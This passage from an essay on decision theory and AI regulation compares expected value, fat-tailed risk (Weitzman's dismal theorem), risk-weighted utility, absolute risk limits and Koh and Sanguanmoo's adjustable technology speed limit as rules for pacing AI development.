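Another way is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But any outcome can be divided into many slightly different versions, each unlikely enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas therefore revise the rule to ignore the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties, though they still find it implausible. The rule would also turn a disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is into one about whether to consider it at all. With a threshold of 1 percent, extinction would count under the AI experts' estimate of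 3 percent but be ignored under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent.

None of this is a reason to dismiss concern about a 5 percent risk, since people buy fire insurance against much smaller chances. The charge of fanaticism is stronger against arguments that rely on minute changes in risk. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, quotes one from Bostrom, who estimates that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, Bostrom argues, cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth many times more than saving a billion people. The same arithmetic could justify almost any haste if a faster launch had an equally small chance of securing those lives.

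### Fat tails

Expected value can also fail as a guide to decisions when nobody can say how bad the worst outcomes might be. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman examined this problem for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). Because people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited evidence, they have to allow for the possibility that the true spread is wider than it looks, which gives extreme outcomes a higher probability. The tails of the distribution stay fat even after people have learned what they can from the data.

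Whether the expected loss is finite can depend on how fat the tail of the distribution is, meaning how slowly probability falls as losses grow. Suppose a loss of 1 has a probability of 10 percent, and each larger loss is ten times as big but 100 times less likely. The expected loss is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on, or about 0.11. If each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 and so on, which grows without limit.

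Consumption can't fall by more than 100 percent, so in economic models an unlimited loss has to come from the utility curve. With a γ above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption c approaches zero. Suppose that in a disaster the chance of consumption falling below a fraction x of today's level is xᵏ, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss then depends on

$$E\left[c^{\,1-\gamma}\right]=\int_0^1 k\,c^{\,k-\gamma}\,dc=\frac{k}{k-\gamma+1}\quad\text{if } k>\gamma-1,$$

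and is infinite otherwise. With γ = 2, the expected loss is finite if the chance of losing at least 99 percent of consumption is 1 in 10,000 (k = 2), but infinite if it is 1 in 100 (k = 1). Multiplying infinity by the probability of the disaster doesn't help, however small that probability is.

Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem. In the version published in 2009, he wrote that fat tails can easily matter more than the discount rate, which economists had treated as the main issue in climate policy.

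William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who created the DICE climate model, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose distributions, but found that the theorem holds only under special conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2010) traces these conditions to the structure of the uncertainty and to risk aversion, and adds that economists can't use ordinary cost-benefit analysis where these conditions hold.

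In the formula above, the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is fat enough and γ is high enough. With log utility, the expected loss in this example is always finite. The theorem also fits extinction less well than it first seems to. In Jones's model with γ = 2, utility reaches zero, the value of being dead, when consumption falls to a seventh of today's level. The unlimited losses come from people who survive on even less, whose utility in the formula is far below that of being dead. If death is the worst that can happen to a person, each person can lose at most 6 units of utility, and the expected loss is finite.

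Weitzman replied to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and later described himself as far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011). The basic ideas do hold up better than the infinite expected loss. Cutting off a fat tail gives a finite answer, but that answer depends on where the tail is cut, and there is little data to guide the choice. If developing AI at full speed, pacing it and halting it all carried an infinite expected loss, a regulator could not use expected loss to rank them.

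### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule for people who want to be cautious without ignoring the odds. In risk-weighted expected utility, as Beckstead and Thomas present it, a function r transforms the probabilities:

$$REU=\sum_x\big[r(P_{\ge x})-r(P_{>x})\big]\,u(x)$$

Here P with the subscript ≥x is the chance of an outcome at least as good as x, and P with the subscript >x is the chance of a better one. A person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 95 percent chance of an improvement counts as about 90 percent, and a 30 percent chance counts as 9 percent.

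With r(p) = p² and the original 5 percent chance of danger, the options come to

- full speed: 0 + 0.9025 × 103 + 0.09 × 97 = 101.7;
- paced course: 80 + 0.9025 × 22 + 0.09 × 78 = 106.9;
- halt: 100.

Pacing now ranks first, with no change in the odds. A much milder function, with an exponent of about 1.3 instead of 2, would still put it ahead of full speed. With an exponent of 4, a halt ranks first. The rule also works well under the split that made minimax regret fail. If the 80 includes a 20 percent chance of extinction, the paced course still comes to 106.8.

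No experiment can show which r a society ought to use, so the rule moves some of the disagreement from probabilities to attitudes toward risk. It also does not prevent fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance p of gaining y is worth r(p) × u(y), which can still grow without limit if utility has no upper limit.

Risk aversion sounds like a reason to protect humanity from extinction. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, has argued that it can be the opposite if some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose survival brings an 80 percent chance of a good future worth 100 and a 20 percent chance of a future of mass suffering worth −200. Its expected value is 40, better than extinction at 0. With r(p) = p², it is worth

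−200 + 0.64 × 300 = −8,

so a person with this attitude to risk would rank extinction above survival. Maximin gives the same ranking whenever there is any chance at all of a future below zero.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the chance of the terrible future is 10 percent instead of 20, survival is worth 43. Estimates of how likely such futures are rest on even less evidence than estimates of extinction. Ranking extinction higher also wouldn't entitle anyone to cause it, since it can be wrong to bring about the better outcome. But Pettigrew's argument does show that caution can favor different policies, depending on which outcome people most want to avoid. A government that feared permanent tyranny more than extinction might reject a safety plan that put all advanced AI under one authority.

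### Absolute limits

A regulator could avoid these comparisons by banning any AI development above a fixed level of risk. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors take this approach in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argue that developers should go slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, and give "under 0.001% per century" as an example. They say extinction isn't comparable to the side effects of a new drug because it is permanent and affects everyone.

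This is a good argument for a low limit, but it doesn't lead to 0.001 percent in particular, and Hendrycks and his co-authors don't derive the figure. Different ways of deriving one give very different answers:

- For someone alive today, 0.001 percent per century is one chance in ten million each year, about the risk of a single car journey. Most people accept far more than that for small conveniences.
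- If a year's delay loses a billionth of humanity's future and safety work cuts AI risk by a tenth each year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 0.000001 percent, a thousand times stricter.
- If humanity also faces other extinction risks of 0.1 percent a year, which a safe superintelligence would end, the wait should stop when AI risk is just under 1 percent, nearly a thousand times looser.

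Nobody could verify the limit by observation. With no other evidence, people would need about 30 million years without an extinction to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 0.001 percent per century. Assessors would have to rely on arguments about how the systems work, and those arguments can be wrong. If the assessors are mistaken once in a thousand cases, and the true risk in those cases is 5 percent, their mistakes alone contribute 0.005 percent, five times the limit.

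The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 percent per company per month is over a million times looser, and even that is hard to enforce. According to Gan's list of what a regulator would have to observe under each pacing proposal, a pause or a minimum share of safety research requires observing how companies use their computing power, while a risk ceiling requires observing the danger itself.

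A strict limit on risk could also delay AI long enough for many people to die who might have been saved. If AI risk starts at 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it takes 81 years to reach 0.001 percent. At today's rate, about five billion people would die of ordinary causes in that time, while removing a 5 percent risk saves about 410 million existing people in expectation. Even if safety work halved the risk every year, about 760 million people would die during the 12-year wait. If AI could have prevented most of those deaths, only the interests of future generations could justify the limit.

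An absolute limit on risk has an advantage over expected value because no predicted future, however wonderful, can justify exceeding it. But it can't guide a choice in which every option exceeds it. If the yearly risk of extinction from war or disease is above one in ten million, even halting AI development would exceed a limit set at that level.

### An adjustable speed limit

A regulator may also not know what a company has learned about its technology or how much the company cares about harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for the rule with the best guaranteed result in this situation. In their model, people learn about the technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up is irreversible, so it may lock in a danger, while waiting delays any benefits.

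The best rule is a simple limit on how far the company can scale the technology at each date. The regulator sets the limit at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and knew only what she knows now. As evidence comes in, she raises the limit or leaves it unchanged. The company can do as it likes below the limit and pays no tax.

A hypothetical example shows why this works. Suppose a system would bring society a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a harm of 10 if it isn't, and the regulator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it isn't. The expected result for society is −2, so she doesn't allow it yet. The company receives the full benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm, so its expected result is +2.8 and it would go ahead if it could. If later evidence cuts the chance of harm to 30 percent, the expected result for society rises to +4 and she can raise the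 limit.

If the company privately discovers that the chance of harm is 95 percent, it expects to lose 1.4 even with its lopsided incentives. It therefore holds back voluntarily, and society avoids an expected loss of 9. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company always cares less about harm, relative to the gains, than society does, so whenever it chooses to slow down, society has good reason to want that too. The company's private information can't make the result worse than if the regulator had steered the technology alone. The drawback is that a company with private proof that its system is safe still has to wait.

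Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that rules without the best worst-case guarantee can perform very badly, sometimes without limit, depending on how the company learns. In the worst case, bad news arrives at a rate that keeps the company just optimistic enough to continue. The newer paper adds that, when technology advances in a finite number of steps, the adjustable speed limit is the only rule that both has the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. The second property matters because a company that expects the rules to change may speed up or hold back to influence them.

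The guarantee covers what the company knows and wants, but not the probability of danger. The model takes the regulator's initial estimate of that probability as given and uses it to calculate expected values. A regulator who started at 40 percent instead of 60 would expect the system to bring +2, and might allow it immediately unless she thought it worth waiting for more evidence. People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe could therefore agree to have a speed limit but disagree about what it should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave its level, and who should set and enforce it, to democratic debate.
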